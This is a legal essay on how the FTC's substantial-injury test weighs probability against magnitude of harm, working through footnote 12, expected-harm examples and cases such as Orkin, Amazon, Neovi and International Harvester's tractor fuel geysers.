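# Probability and magnitude of harm under the FTC's substantial-injury test

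## The FTC's unfairness test and its footnote on risk

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the United States agency that protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. It may ban a practice as unfair only if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. Often the injury has already happened by the time the Commission acts, as when a company has billed people for things they never ordered. When the injury is only a possibility, as with a product that could catch fire, the Commission has to consider both how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. Lawyers disagree about how the two combine, and the disagreement matters most for harms that are very unlikely and very large, such as a catastrophe caused by an artificial intelligence system.

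### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Congress created the Commission in 1914. Its main power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which is section 45 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Section 5 prohibits "unfair methods of competition", which is a matter of antitrust law. It also prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", the basis of the Commission's consumer protection work. Section 5 does not cover banks, airlines, common carriers and a few other kinds of business. When the Commission believes a company has broken Section 5, it issues a complaint, holds a hearing and, if it finds a violation, orders the company to stop. The company can appeal to a federal court of appeals, which must accept the Commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them. The Commission can also make rules that define a practice as unfair for every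 business under its jurisdiction.

For most of the FTC's history, a president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the Supreme Court ended that protection in June 2026, when it voted six to three to uphold President Trump's dismissal of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter. A president can now replace commissioners because of how they apply Section 5.

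Deception and unfairness are separate grounds for action. Federal Reserve guidance for bank examiners treats a practice as deceptive if it misleads or is likely to mislead a consumer, the consumer's understanding of it is reasonable, and the misleading point is material, meaning that it matters to the consumer's decision. A practice can be unfair without involving any falsehood. J. Howard Beales, who directed the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, gave the example of "mousetrapping" in a 2003 conference paper. The Commission had sued a man who registered some 6,000 misspellings of popular web addresses. Visitors who mistyped an address landed on one of his sites, where closing one window opened several more, and some people needed twenty minutes to get out. The Commission's staff had tried to treat this as deception, on the theory that the "x" in the corner of a window is an implied promise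 to close it. Beales thought this theory trivialized the harm, and the Commission alleged unfairness instead.

Another difference is that the Commission must weigh benefits to consumers in an unfairness case but not in a deception case, because a material lie hardly ever benefits them. The distinction between the two grounds can decide a case about risk. In *International Harvester* (1984), the Commission held that the company's silence about the rare danger of its tractors spraying burning fuel was unfair but not deceptive.

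### Why Congress pressed the agency in 1980

Congress left the word "unfair" undefined on purpose. In 1914 the House conferees wrote that there was "no limit to human inventiveness in this field" and that a list of unfair practices would be "an endless task". The original ban covered only unfair methods of competition, but in 1938 Congress extended it to practices that hurt consumers directly. The Commission first set out general criteria in 1964, in a rule on cigarette advertising. It would ask whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury. The Supreme Court quoted these criteria with apparent approval in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972).

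On Beales's account, the Commission then treated the criteria as alternatives. It could call a practice unfair because it was immoral or went against some public policy, without asking what consumers gained from it. Michael Pertschuk, who chaired the agency in the late 1970s, suggested that unfairness might even reach tax cheats and polluters. The most damaging proposal, in 1978, concerned television advertising to children. The staff gave the Commission three remedies to consider: a ban on advertising to children, a narrower ban on advertising the sugary foods worst for their teeth, and a requirement that the industry pay for nutritional or health messages to balance such advertisements. *The Washington Post* called the agency the "National Nanny".

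Beales was hardly a neutral historian, since he adapted his account from a monograph he had written with Timothy Muris, the chairman he served under. In February 1980 the Senate debated a bill that would have replaced "unfair" with "false" in the standard for advertising. Senator Edmund Muskie (1980), who saw the period differently from Beales, called this "overkill". He was not persuaded that advertising to children should be banned, but he denied that the Commission had abused its standard and saw no reason to rewrite the law to stop one proceeding. He also mistakenly told the Senate that advertisers were protected because the Commission had to prove a practice both unfair and deceptive, whereas the statute has "or" between the two words.

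Congress also put pressure on the FTC through funding and legislation. The agency's authorization had expired in 1977, and *The FTC in the 1980's*, an analysis of the legislation that followed, describes how it relied on a series of temporary funding resolutions while the House and Senate argued. At one point the money ran out and the FTC closed for several days. In May 1980 Congress passed the FTC Improvements Act, which suspended the children's advertising proceeding and barred the Commission from starting new rulemakings against commercial advertising on grounds of unfairness.

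The Policy Statement came out of this quarrel. On 13 June 1980 Senators Wendell Ford and John Danforth, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate's consumer subcommittee, wrote to the Commission that they planned hearings on unfairness. They asked about cases that did not involve the content of advertising, and whether Congress should confine the agency to false or deceptive advertisements. The FTC (1980) replied on 17 December in a letter signed by all five commissioners. The commissioners conceded that the meaning of unfairness was "not immediately obvious" and that the uncertainty had troubled some businesses, and they set out to replace it with a concrete framework.

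### The three-part test

The commissioners centered that framework on consumer injury. They dropped immoral or unethical conduct as a criterion, saying the Commission had never relied on it alone, and kept public policy mainly as evidence of injury. An injury makes a practice unfair only if it passes three tests.

The injury must be substantial, which in most cases means a loss of money. One of the Commission's examples was a company whose servicemen took apart people's home furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. Unwarranted risks to health and safety can also qualify. The Commission's example was a firm that handed out free sample razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. Hurt feelings and offended tastes ordinarily do not qualify.

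The benefits of the practice to consumers or to competition must not outweigh the injury. Most practices cause some injury and bring some benefit. For example, a seller who leaves out complicated technical data makes it harder for consumers to choose well but may be able to charge less. The Commission undertook to act against a practice only if it was "injurious in its net effects", and to consider the burdens a remedy would place on society, including extra paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

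Finally, the injury must be one that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. The commissioners expected people to avoid bad bargains on their own. They saw a role for the agency when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice, for example by withholding critical information about price or performance. They did not consider an injury reasonably avoidable just because a consumer could in theory have hired independent experts to test every product before buying it, since few could afford to.

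Since an injury has to pass all three tests, a danger that counts as substantial can still be lawful if the benefits outweigh it or consumers could have avoided it.

### Footnote 12

The commissioners set a lower limit on substantial injury: "The Commission is not concerned with trivial or merely speculative harms." In footnote 12, attached to that sentence, they added that an injury may still be "sufficiently substantial" if it "does a small harm to a large number of people" or "raises a significant risk of concrete harm".

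The word "however" shows that the footnote qualifies the sentence above it. The first half qualifies "trivial". Losing a dollar is trivial to the person who loses it, but when a million people each lose a dollar, the Commission may treat the million-dollar total as substantial. The second half qualifies "speculative". An injury that has not happened, and may never happen, is speculative in one ordinary sense, but it can still count if the risk is significant and the harm concrete. Because "or" joins the two halves, meeting either condition is enough.

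"Concrete" describes the harm and "significant" describes the risk. The distinction is useful because people call a harm speculative both when it is unlikely and when nobody can say what it would consist of. A burn from a faulty heater is concrete even if it rarely happens, while a vague unease about heaters is not, even if many people feel it. "Significant" is harder to interpret. The commissioners attached no figure to it, and they did not explain whether the probability must be high enough on its own or whether the gravity of the harm can help make a risk significant. Ordinary English allows both readings. Most people would call a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying on the operating table significant, but not the same chance of rain.

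A federal court applied the footnote in 1985, in *American Financial Services Association v. FTC*. A trade association of lenders and a South Carolina state agency had challenged a Commission rule that restricted two terms in consumer loan contracts. One let the lender seize the borrower's household goods after a missed payment, without going to court, and the other let the lender collect the borrower's wages directly from the employer. The Commission had found that lenders rarely seized household goods, because used furniture and linen fetched little or nothing. Replacing them, however, was expensive for the family that lost them. Judge Patricia Wald (1985), writing for the majority, quoted footnote 12 and held that the harms were "neither trivial or speculative", because the contract terms either caused economic harm or created "a significant risk" of it.

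So a court accepted that risk can be part of substantial injury nine years before Congress put the test into the statute. But the case is weak evidence of how small a risk can count, because the record also showed actual harm. The Commission had found that lenders commonly used the threat of seizure to make people pay, and that many workers lost their jobs after a lender claimed their wages. Wald therefore did not need to ask whether the remote chance of a seizure would have been enough on its own.

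### The 1994 statute

The Policy Statement was a letter, and a later Commission could have abandoned it. The agency itself recommended a statutory definition of unfairness to two other senators in 1982, but Congress did not reauthorize the FTC again until 1994. The U.S. Senate's *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1993* (1993) included a sentence on unfairness. Its three sponsors included Danforth, one of the two senators who had prompted the Policy Statement. The House and Senate then had to settle their differences over the unfairness standard, and *FTC reauthorization*, in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet, reported the House's approval of the compromise on 25 July 1994. The U.S. Congress' *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1994* (1994) became law on 26 August. It kept the Senate bill's sentence word for word and added two more that let the Commission consider public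 policy as evidence but not as the primary basis of a finding.

Under Section 5(n), the Commission has "no authority" to declare a practice unfair unless the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's "countervailing benefits" to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. These are the Policy Statement's three tests, now a limit on the agency's power, and the Commission must establish all three.

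Congress did not carry footnote 12 into Section 5(n). It left out the terms "significant risk", "trivial" and "speculative", and used the phrase "likely to cause" instead. Under the Policy Statement, a significant risk of concrete harm can itself be a substantial injury. Section 5(n) does not define "substantial injury", and it applies likelihood to whether the practice will cause the injury.

One argument is that Congress adopted "substantial injury" with the meaning the Commission had given it, including the footnote. A practice that creates a significant risk would then count as causing substantial injury, without any need to show that the feared event was likely. The other argument is that Congress chose "likely" as its own measure of probability, so a harm that will almost certainly never occur would not meet the test, however severe it would be. It remains an open question whether a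 graver harm can satisfy the test at a lower probability (the sliding-scale reading) or whether every harm must first reach some minimum probability (the threshold reading).

### Probability, magnitude and expected harm

Three terms are needed to discuss that question precisely. The probability of a harm is the chance that it will happen, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Its magnitude is how bad it would be, in dollars, injuries or deaths. Expected harm combines them: multiply the probability of each possible outcome by the magnitude of the harm in that outcome, and add up the results. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and harms m₁, m₂ and so on, then

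expected harm = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …

Suppose one company overcharges a million customers by a dollar each. The harm is certain, so the expected harm is $1 million. Another company sells a home battery with a design fault. The fault has a 1-in-10 chance of costing customers $2 million in total and a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing them $800 million. Otherwise it does no damage. The expected harm is (0.1 × $2 million) + (0.001 × $800 million), or $200,000 + $800,000, which is also $1 million. Four-fifths of the battery's expected harm comes from the 1-in-1,000 outcome.

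The overcharge easily fits the first half of footnote 12. The battery's worst outcome counts only if a 1 in 1,000 chance can be "significant", the Commission's term, or can make an injury "likely", Congress's term.

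## Small harms to many people

Under the first half of footnote 12, a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. The usual justification is that a company that takes a dollar from each of a million people gains as much as one that takes a million dollars from a single person, but only the person who lost a million dollars has a good reason to sue. This reasoning works well when the losses are certain, but it is less clear that it works for losses that may never happen.

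### Why nobody sues over a small loss

The Commission may file a complaint only in the public interest, and in the Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Klesner* (1929), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that this interest must be "specific and substantial". He explained that it sometimes is because the total loss is serious and widespread while "the loss to each of the individuals affected is too small" to justify a private suit. The Commission lost the case. A Washington decorator had called his business the "Shade Shop" to spite a former subtenant who traded under that name, but nobody claimed that the public had lost money by it.

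Suppose a seller wrongly takes $12 from each of 100,000 people, and a lawsuit costs $500 in fees and lost time. None of them will sue, even if certain to win, so the seller keeps $1.2 million and has an incentive to do the same again.

Class actions, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint, are a partial remedy. Klerman, in an article on Judge Richard Posner's opinions, writes that Posner valued them most where many people had suffered small and similar injuries, because otherwise no one would sue and nothing would deter the wrongdoer. "Only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30", Posner wrote. Even a successful class action may leave most victims with nothing, because members usually have to claim their share, and response rates in some settlements were "astonishingly low", according to a speech published by the FTC. A public agency can act even when no single victim has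 enough at stake to sue.

### Orkin's lifetime guarantees

The leading case is *Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988), in which Judge Clark wrote the opinion for the federal appeals court in Atlanta. Between 1966 and 1975, Orkin sold termite treatments with a "lifetime" guarantee that lasted as long as the building did. Customers kept the guarantee in force by paying an annual renewal fee, and the contract stated the amount.

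In 1980 Orkin's president, Gary Rollins, wrote a memorandum on the pros and cons of charging more. The advantage was extra income of $2,286,614, which he calculated from a 40% increase on 232,969 accounts, less 5% for cancellations. He listed as one drawback that "there could be customer lawsuits and complaints". These accounts paid about $26 a year on average, so the increase cost a typical customer about $10 and was worth more than $2 million a year to Orkin.

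Orkin began sending notices that August to about 207,000 customers. It raised each fee by 40% or to $25, whichever was greater, so an $18 fee became $25.20 and a $37 fee became $51.80. By August 1984, some 142,900 customers were subject to the higher fees, and Orkin estimated that the increases had brought in $7,515,674 through the end of that year. That is about $53 per customer, or $12 a year, but it probably overstates the typical loss because some of the money came from customers who later canceled. Beales put the cost at about $7 a year.

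The Commission found the increases unfair and ordered Orkin to reverse them, and Clark's court upheld the order. Orkin had deceived no one, and each customer's annual loss might be small, but Clark held that the injury was still substantial because the company had collected more than $7 million it had no right to. He quoted Brandeis's passage from *Klesner* in a footnote.

Orkin argued that the "remarkably low percentage" of customers who objected showed how little the fixed fee had mattered to them. The administrative law judge, who first decides a case within the agency, rejected this argument in the initial decision published by the FTC (1986). He reasoned that customers who kept paying year after year evidently valued the guarantee, and that a private lawsuit might cost them too much. Orkin did restore the old fee for about 21,500 people, but customers had to complain to get it unless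 they had signed up in 1968, when an advertising campaign promised that the fee "never increases". Few people are likely to complain when each has little to gain by it.

The $7.5 million was a transfer from customers to Orkin, so an economist would not count all of it as a loss to society. The administrative law judge identified a further harm, that buyers could no longer rely on prices. If a seller can quote a low fee and raise it after the customer has signed, an inefficient company can look cheaper than an efficient one, and comparison shopping no longer favors the better firm. The unfairness test concerns injury to consumers and does not require this kind of loss, but the loss helps explain why a legislature would care about transfers.

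In the Justice Department's December 1988 brief opposing Supreme Court review in *Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, government lawyers denied that the ruling exposed businesses to penalties for "any breach" of a form contract. They stressed that the case involved thousands of contracts and millions of dollars, and that customers had no reasonable way to avoid the harm. There is no fixed minimum for the total harm, however. Beales thought that even a modest total could be substantial if it was large compared with the benefits of the practice, as when the company was small.

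### In-app purchases and unverified checks

In a 2016 ruling against Amazon, Judge John Coughenour applied the same reasoning to in-app purchases. Children playing supposedly free games on Amazon's devices could buy virtual goods with their parents' money, often without the parents' consent. The charges ranged from 99 cents to $99.99, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Amazon Faces Judgment in Case Over In-App Fees for Children*. Coughenour based his finding of substantial injury on the millions of dollars billed without a mechanism for consent, the thousands of complaints, and the time customers spent seeking refunds (Carrier Management, 2016). He counted unauthorized billing "even for small purchases" as part of the harm, according to Mondaq's *Amazon Found Liable for Billing Parents for Children's Unauthorized In-App Charges*.

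Amazon replied that it gave refunds freely. Judge Coughenour answered, in a passage the FTC quoted in its summary of the ruling, that Amazon had confused the complaints with "the total universe of injury". Many customers had probably never noticed the charges. The Commission may count a loss toward the total even if it is so small that the victim does not know about it.

Courts often cite *Federal Trade Commission v. Neovi, Inc* for the rule about small harms, although it is a less typical example. Neovi ran Qchex, a website where users could create checks and send them by post or email. The site did little to verify that users owned the accounts they drew on, so anyone with a stranger's account details could draw checks on that account. Judge McKeown (2010) wrote that over six years the company froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth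 more than $402,750,000, over half the value of all checks drawn through the site.

McKeown quoted footnote 12 on small harm to a large number of people, but the average check from a frozen account was for about $2,600, and one woman in the record lost $3,000 to a swindler. The case is more useful on predictability. Qchex's president testified that the company had expected fraud from the start, though it could not have known whose account a fraudster would use next. McKeown held that a business can be liable for injuries that other people inflict if those injuries are "a predictable consequence" of what the business does. The fraud had already happened by the time of the lawsuit, so the court did not have to decide how to treat harm that had not yet happened.

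### Three practices with the same expected harm

The three practices below each have an expected harm of $10 million.

In case A, a telephone company adds an unauthorized $1 to the bills of 10 million customers. The loss is certain and totals $10 million.

In case B, a manufacturer sells one heater to each of one million households. Each heater has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an injury that costs the owner $1 million, and the heaters fail independently. The expected number of injuries is 10 (1,000,000 × 1/100,000), for an expected total cost of $10 million.

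In case C, a company runs an industrial process with a one in a million chance of causing a single accident that would cost consumers $10 trillion. The expected cost is $10 million.

| | A: certain overcharge | B: independent risks | C: single catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of any harm | 100% | 99.995% | 0.0001% |
| Usual result | Exactly $10 million | About $5 million to $15 million | No harm |

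The figure of 99.995% comes from working out the chance that every heater is harmless. One heater is harmless with probability 1 − 1/100,000. Since the heaters are independent, the chance that all one million are harmless is

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 0.000045

which leaves a chance of about 99.995% that at least one person is hurt. The number hurt is also fairly predictable. It will fall between 5 and 15 about 92% of the time. With more heaters the prediction improves. A manufacturer that sold 100 million of them would expect 1,000 injuries, with a typical deviation of only about 3% either way, and could budget for the claims as it budgets for steel.

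Nobody could budget for the industrial accident in that way. In 999,999 cases out of a million it costs nothing, and in the remaining case it costs a million times the expected harm, so no possible outcome is close to $10 million. Even if the company took the same risk every year for a century, the total chance of an accident would be about 1 in 10,000.

The heaters differ from the industrial process mainly because they fail separately, and less because the process has a smaller probability of harm. Suppose the $10 trillion loss would fall on 10 million people, at $1 million each. Each person then has a one in a million chance of losing $1 million. If those chances were independent, about ten people would suffer the loss, just as with the heaters. If a single accident would cause all the losses, either everyone loses $1 million or no one does. Each person's risk is the same in both cases,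 but independent risks lead to a predictable number of injuries, while the risk of a single accident almost always leads to none.

This limits what the cases on small harms can prove. When the Commission added up Orkin's overcharges, it was adding losses that different people had all actually borne. Adding up the heater injuries in advance reliably forecasts a total of that kind. The $10 million in case C instead combines mutually exclusive outcomes, only one of which will happen. Treating it like Orkin's $7.5 million requires the further premise that a possible loss counts in proportion to its probability. That premise may be right, but it does not follow from the fact that many small losses make a large one, and Clark, Coughenour and McKeown did not need it.

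Brandeis's point about private lawsuits does not fill the gap either. It fits the telephone overcharge exactly but the heaters poorly, because someone with a $1 million injury has ample reason to sue. In case C, private lawsuits would also fail, but because no company could pay $10 trillion. That is a good argument for having some public authority control the risk beforehand, but it does not settle whether the risk is a substantial injury under Section 5.

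The statute covers the heaters much more easily than the industrial process. The heaters have a 99.995% chance of hurting somebody, so they are likely to cause injury in any ordinary sense, even though each owner is very unlikely to be hurt. The industrial process is not likely to injure anyone. *International Harvester*, in which tractors sprayed burning fuel, was a real case similar to the heaters.

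### Judging conduct before the outcome is known

The best reply for counting case C is that the law should judge conduct by what people could know when they acted. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something the law rightly forbids. If the Commission judged the industrial process by its results, it would almost always find nothing wrong, and it would object only after the $10 trillion was lost. On this view, the company should get no credit for the fact that the accident will probably never happen, because it had no right to count on that luck.

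The reply suits the FTC particularly well because the agency's orders mostly govern future conduct. In his dissent in *FTC v. Gratz* (1920), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Unfairness and Unconscionability*, Brandeis wrote that a Commission proceeding neither punishes nor compensates but is "strictly a preventive measure". In 1966 the Supreme Court endorsed the dissent's broader view of the Commission's power to declare practices unfair. The order in *Orkin*, for example, made the company stop overcharging. To win refunds of the money already collected, the Justice Department explained, the Commission would have had to bring a separate lawsuit and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Congress also wrote "likely to cause" into Section 5(n), so the Commission can act before anyone is hurt.

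I would be wrong, then, to dismiss case C merely because nothing has happened yet.

The reply settles when the Commission should judge a practice, but not how much weight a small probability deserves. A regulator could prohibit practices with an expected harm of at least $10 million, or practices with at least a 1% chance of serious total harm, and could apply either rule before any harm occurred. The first rule would prohibit all three practices, while the second would prohibit the overcharge and the heaters but not the industrial process.

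A common argument for the first rule is that gains and losses average out over many decisions. An agency that oversees thousands of products like the heater will see total injuries close to the expected number, so minimizing expected harm also minimizes actual harm. The averaging hardly works for case C. If a thousand companies each ran an independent process of that kind, the chance of even one accident would still be only about 0.1%, and it would take a million such processes to raise it to 63%. An agency that banned a thousand of them would very probably have prevented nothing, and consumers would have lost whatever benefits the processes brought. The ban would also have removed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss, and many people would think that reason enough for it. We can't use averaging to choose between these two views of the ban, and philosophers disagree about whether expected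 value is a sound guide to such cases at all.

The probability of an unprecedented accident is also hard to prove. A manufacturer that has sold a million heaters and received ten injury reports can estimate the failure rate fairly well. An industrial process that has never had an accident provides much less information, because a clean record is likely whether the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, one in a million or one in a billion. The expected harm would be $10 billion at one in a thousand and $10,000 at one in a billion. When Neovi complained that the trial court had relied on "speculation, not evidence", McKeown could point to the share of checks that came from accounts frozen for fraud. For an accident without precedent, the Commission would have to rely on engineering models, near misses and expert judgment, all of which the company would dispute.

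## Rare but severe physical injuries

*In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), a Federal Trade Commission case, concerned farm tractors that occasionally sprayed hot gasoline over their drivers and had already injured some of them. Any one tractor was very unlikely to hurt anybody, but the burns could be fatal. The Commission held that the failure to warn customers was unfair, but that the accidents were too rare for the omission to be deceptive.

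### Fuel geysering

Between 1939 and 1978, International Harvester built gasoline tractors with the fuel tank just behind the engine, in front of the driver. The engine and the hot air from the radiator fan could make the fuel as much as 65°F hotter than the surrounding air. Gasoline begins to boil at about 95°F, so the fuel often boiled in ordinary use. A vent in the fuel cap let the vapor out. When vapor formed faster than it could escape, pressure built up and kept the remaining liquid from boiling even as it got hotter. If the driver then took off the cap, the pressure dropped, the fuel boiled all at once, and gasoline shot out of the opening. The parties called this "fuel geysering".

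In one of the company's own tests, at a tank pressure of two pounds per square inch, a geyser rose 20 feet and the tank lost seven gallons. Normal operation could produce five pounds per square inch. Parts of the exhaust reached 1,200°F, far above the temperature at which gasoline ignites without a spark. Wayne Shawback, a farmer, testified that he reached for the ignition switch as soon as the gasoline hit him, but by then he was "one ball of fire".

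A properly fastened cap never came off by itself, so a geyser happened only if someone opened the cap or closed it badly. High pressure in the tank could make the engine sputter, surge or stall as if it were running out of fuel, and some older models had no fuel gauge. A driver who suspected an empty tank would stop and open the cap to check, when the high pressure made that most dangerous.

Harvester received complaints about geysering in 1955, learned of the first injury in 1957, and was defending lawsuits by 1963. Its early warnings reached few of the people in danger. A 1958 bulletin went only to dealers, who generally did not pass such bulletins on. In 1963 the company added a warning to the manuals for new tractors, but it did not mention geysering or update the manuals for older models. In 1976 it designed a warning decal for the fuel tank, but it built only 980 gasoline tractors after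 1975. In August 1980 it wrote to about 630,000 customers, described the danger plainly, and offered them a free cap that would prevent it.

### An accident rate below 0.001 percent

John Mathias, the administrative law judge who heard the case, counted 1,363,063 tractors of the models in question, which the Commission rounded to 1.3 million. Mathias found evidence of more than 90 alleged geysering incidents between the mid-1950s and August 1981. Twelve people suffered serious burns, and one of them, Charles Kraus, died. Harvester acknowledged two more deaths in fuel fires that might have involved geysering. The true totals were probably higher, because the company had lost or discarded some early files and some farmers never reported their accidents.

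Dividing the known injuries by the number of tractors gives

12 ÷ 1,300,000 ≈ 0.0000092

or about 0.0009 percent. That is one injury for every 108,000 tractors over more than 40 years, close to the 1 in 100,000 assumed for the heaters in the earlier example.

The figure depends on the unit. Counting every recorded geyser, including those that hurt no one, gives about one per 14,000 tractors. Harvester preferred to count hours of use. Commissioner Paul Rand Dixon, who voted against bringing the case in 1980, noted the company's estimate of one geyser per 500 million operating hours, which it based on a lower count of roughly 30 to 60 incidents. A very small risk per hour can still injure a dozen people when more than a million machines run for decades.

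### Why the silence was not deceptive

Judge Mathias had found Harvester's silence both deceptive and unfair. He reasoned that a company that sells a tractor implies that the tractor is safe to use, apart from obvious or well-known hazards. Harvester had known of a hidden hazard since at least 1963 and had not adequately told its customers about it until 1980.

The Commission reversed him on deception. Commissioner Douglas, who wrote the opinion, agreed that a seller who offers goods for sale implicitly promises that they are reasonably fit for their intended use and free of gross safety hazards. But he did not think the promise covered every improbable danger. A tractor with an accident rate below 0.001 percent was reasonably fit for farm work, so Harvester's implied promise was true. Douglas pointed out that a government study of tractor accidents had no separate category for geysering.

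The company had made no false promise and had only failed to mention something. Douglas called this a "pure omission", which is silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning. He would not treat pure omissions as deceptive, because buyers can be mistaken about almost anything and sellers cannot know which mistakes matter to whom. Someone might want to know the sodium content of canned beans, or the canner's policy on trade with Chile. There were also dozens of ways to get hurt on a tractor. If failing to mention them counted as deception, the Commission would have had to require disclosure of every one, whatever the expense to sellers and their customers, because it does not compare costs and benefits in a deception case.

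The low accident rate thus mattered to the deception charge because it affected what buyers could understand the seller to be promising. It did not make a burned farmer's injuries any less severe. Douglas denied that the rate was "inconsequential", and he thought people injured in rare accidents might well deserve a remedy under another part of the Act. In such close cases, he wanted the Commission to compare costs and benefits first, as the unfairness test requires.

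### Why it was unfair

Douglas took one paragraph to find the injury substantial. One person had died and eleven others had suffered burns, and many survivors had severe disfigurement, restricted movement or lasting psychological harm. He conceded that the victims were few, but cited footnote 12 for the rule that "a very severe harm to a small number" of people also counts.

This was a loose reading of the footnote, which mentions small harm to many people and "a significant risk of concrete harm" but not severe harm to a few. Douglas may have thought that the severity of a harm helps make a risk significant. If so, *International Harvester* gives some support to the sliding-scale reading. However, he did not explain the point, and because the twelve injuries had already happened, the case involved a small number of victims, not a small probability that anyone would become one.

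Douglas wrote that unfairness cases "usually involve actual and completed harms". He added in a note that the Commission could also act on likely injury, because the Policy Statement refers to health and safety "risks", but that it did not usually do so.

#### The cost of a warning

The main benefit of staying silent was avoiding the cost of warnings, which customers eventually pay through higher prices. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that Harvester's 1980 campaign, including the advertisements and the 630,000 letters, cost about $2.8 million. Earlier testing and monitoring were additional costs.

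The campaign therefore cost about $4.44 for each customer who received a letter. If it had prevented all twelve serious injuries, it would have cost about $233,000 per injury. That figure is only a rough guide, because a warning sent in 1963 could not have helped anyone already burned but might have prevented injuries that were never recorded.

Douglas did not attempt this kind of calculation. He wrote that the Commission did not seek "an unrealistic degree of precision" by putting an exact price on an injury or a life, and that it gave consumers the benefit of the doubt in close cases about safety. But he wanted costs to be proportionate to benefits, and said the Commission would not impose millions of dollars in costs "to prevent a bruised elbow". In this case he had no doubt that the injuries outweighed the expense, and he suggested that a clear warning in the operating manual might have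 been enough and cost less.

If the accident rate and the cost of warning had been the same, but each of the twelve victims had only bruised an elbow, the Commission would presumably have dismissed the case. Severity could therefore make a warning worthwhile even though very few tractors ever hurt anyone. But Douglas made the remark while weighing costs against benefits, not while deciding whether a harm that had not yet happened, and probably never would, could be a substantial injury.

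#### Could farmers have avoided the danger?

Harvester's best defense was that farmers could have protected themselves by not opening the fuel cap on a hot or running tractor. Douglas agreed that this would have prevented every geyser, but he held that people can reasonably avoid a danger only if they know both what precaution to take and why it is necessary. The farmers knew to keep open flames away from the tank, but they did not know that the fuel could erupt.

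Their experience had taught them the opposite. One farmer had removed gas caps "many, many" times without trouble. Another, Clowes, used to loosen his cap several times a day because he disliked the hissing. A puff of air would come out and the noise would stop, but he was later in a geysering accident.

Some of Harvester's own engineers did not believe in the danger either. One, who had spent 40 years around tractors, said he could not conceive of a fuel geyser. Judge Mathias asked how farmers could be expected to foresee something that engineers could not imagine. In his discussion of deception, Douglas instead cited similar evidence, the testers' habit of removing caps, as a sign of how improbable geysers were.

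Both inferences are reasonable, and together they explain why a low probability of harm does not always help the seller. The rarer an accident is, the less chance consumers have to learn about it from experience. A farmer who had safely opened a thousand caps had good reason to think the next one would be safe too. Only someone who collected reports from many farms, as Harvester did, could see the pattern.

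### A violation without an order

The Commission's staff wanted an order requiring Harvester to disclose safety hazards on all its farm equipment. Douglas rejected this because he could not see how to define "safety hazard" without listing every possible cause of an accident. Mathias had also worried that the expense might bankrupt a struggling company that still supplied parts for the old tractors.

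Douglas also decided against the usual alternative, an order limited to the conduct in the case, which the Commission normally issues even if the company has already stopped. The 1980 campaign had done everything an order could do, and Mathias had found that Harvester committed to the campaign before it knew of the Commission's interest. The company had also stopped making gasoline tractors in 1978, as the industry moved to diesel. Dixon had made a similar argument four years earlier, predicting that a lawsuit would add little or nothing to the protection owners were already getting.

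This outcome affects the value of *International Harvester* as a precedent. The Commission decided the case after 34 days of contested hearings with 50 witnesses. But the FTC Act lets a company appeal only if the Commission has ordered it to stop a practice. Harvester received no such order, so no court reviewed Douglas's reasoning. The Commission also did not have to consider what a remedy would cost, because it imposed none.

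### What "at risk" means

Commissioner Patricia Bailey agreed that Harvester had acted unfairly and, after some hesitation, that the case needed no order. She dissented on deception, arguing that farmers had reasonably assumed the tractors were safe and that Harvester had misled them by keeping quiet.

Bailey was "frankly dismayed" that Douglas had relied on the accident rate. She knew of no earlier decision that required injuries to reach a certain frequency before a seller's silence about a hidden danger could be deceptive. She also thought he was judging the company with hindsight. She argued that, however many accidents follow, a promise of safety means the same thing on the day of the sale.

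Bailey preferred to ask whether the company could foresee the danger. All the tractors could build up pressure, drivers were reasonably likely to open the cap, and Harvester knew both facts. In her view, the risk was present "each and every time" a farmer used the machine. She thought Douglas's reasoning could lead to an absurd result. If geysers had killed or disfigured 130 farmers, about ten times as many as in the record, the rate would still have been only 0.01 percent, and he might still have said that the tractors were reasonably safe and Harvester's silence was not deceptive.

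Douglas agreed in a footnote that the question was about risk, but he considered 40 years of accidents among hundreds of thousands of tractors the best available measure of it. He saw no kind of risk other than statistical risk. He acknowledged that people say in conversation that someone is "at risk", but in that sense everyone is at risk of everything all the time. Without "any measure of the probability of occurrence", he wrote, this everyday notion of risk could not lead to usable rules of liability. If the Commission had no experience of a problem, it would rely on "the most probative indirect evidence that is available".

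Douglas was right that a risk must have some size. Bailey herself repeatedly called the risk "substantial", which makes sense only if some risks are larger than others. Nor does the fact that drivers were likely to open the cap mean that an injury was likely. Several things had to happen:

P(injury) = P(cap opened) × P(geyser if the cap is opened) × P(burn if there is a geyser)

Over the life of a tractor, somebody would almost certainly open the cap while the engine was hot. About 13 percent of the recorded geysers caused serious burns. The probability of an injury was still tiny, because opening the cap hardly ever produced a geyser. Bailey showed that somebody was likely to open a hot cap and that the company knew about the geysers and burns, but did not show how likely the whole sequence was.

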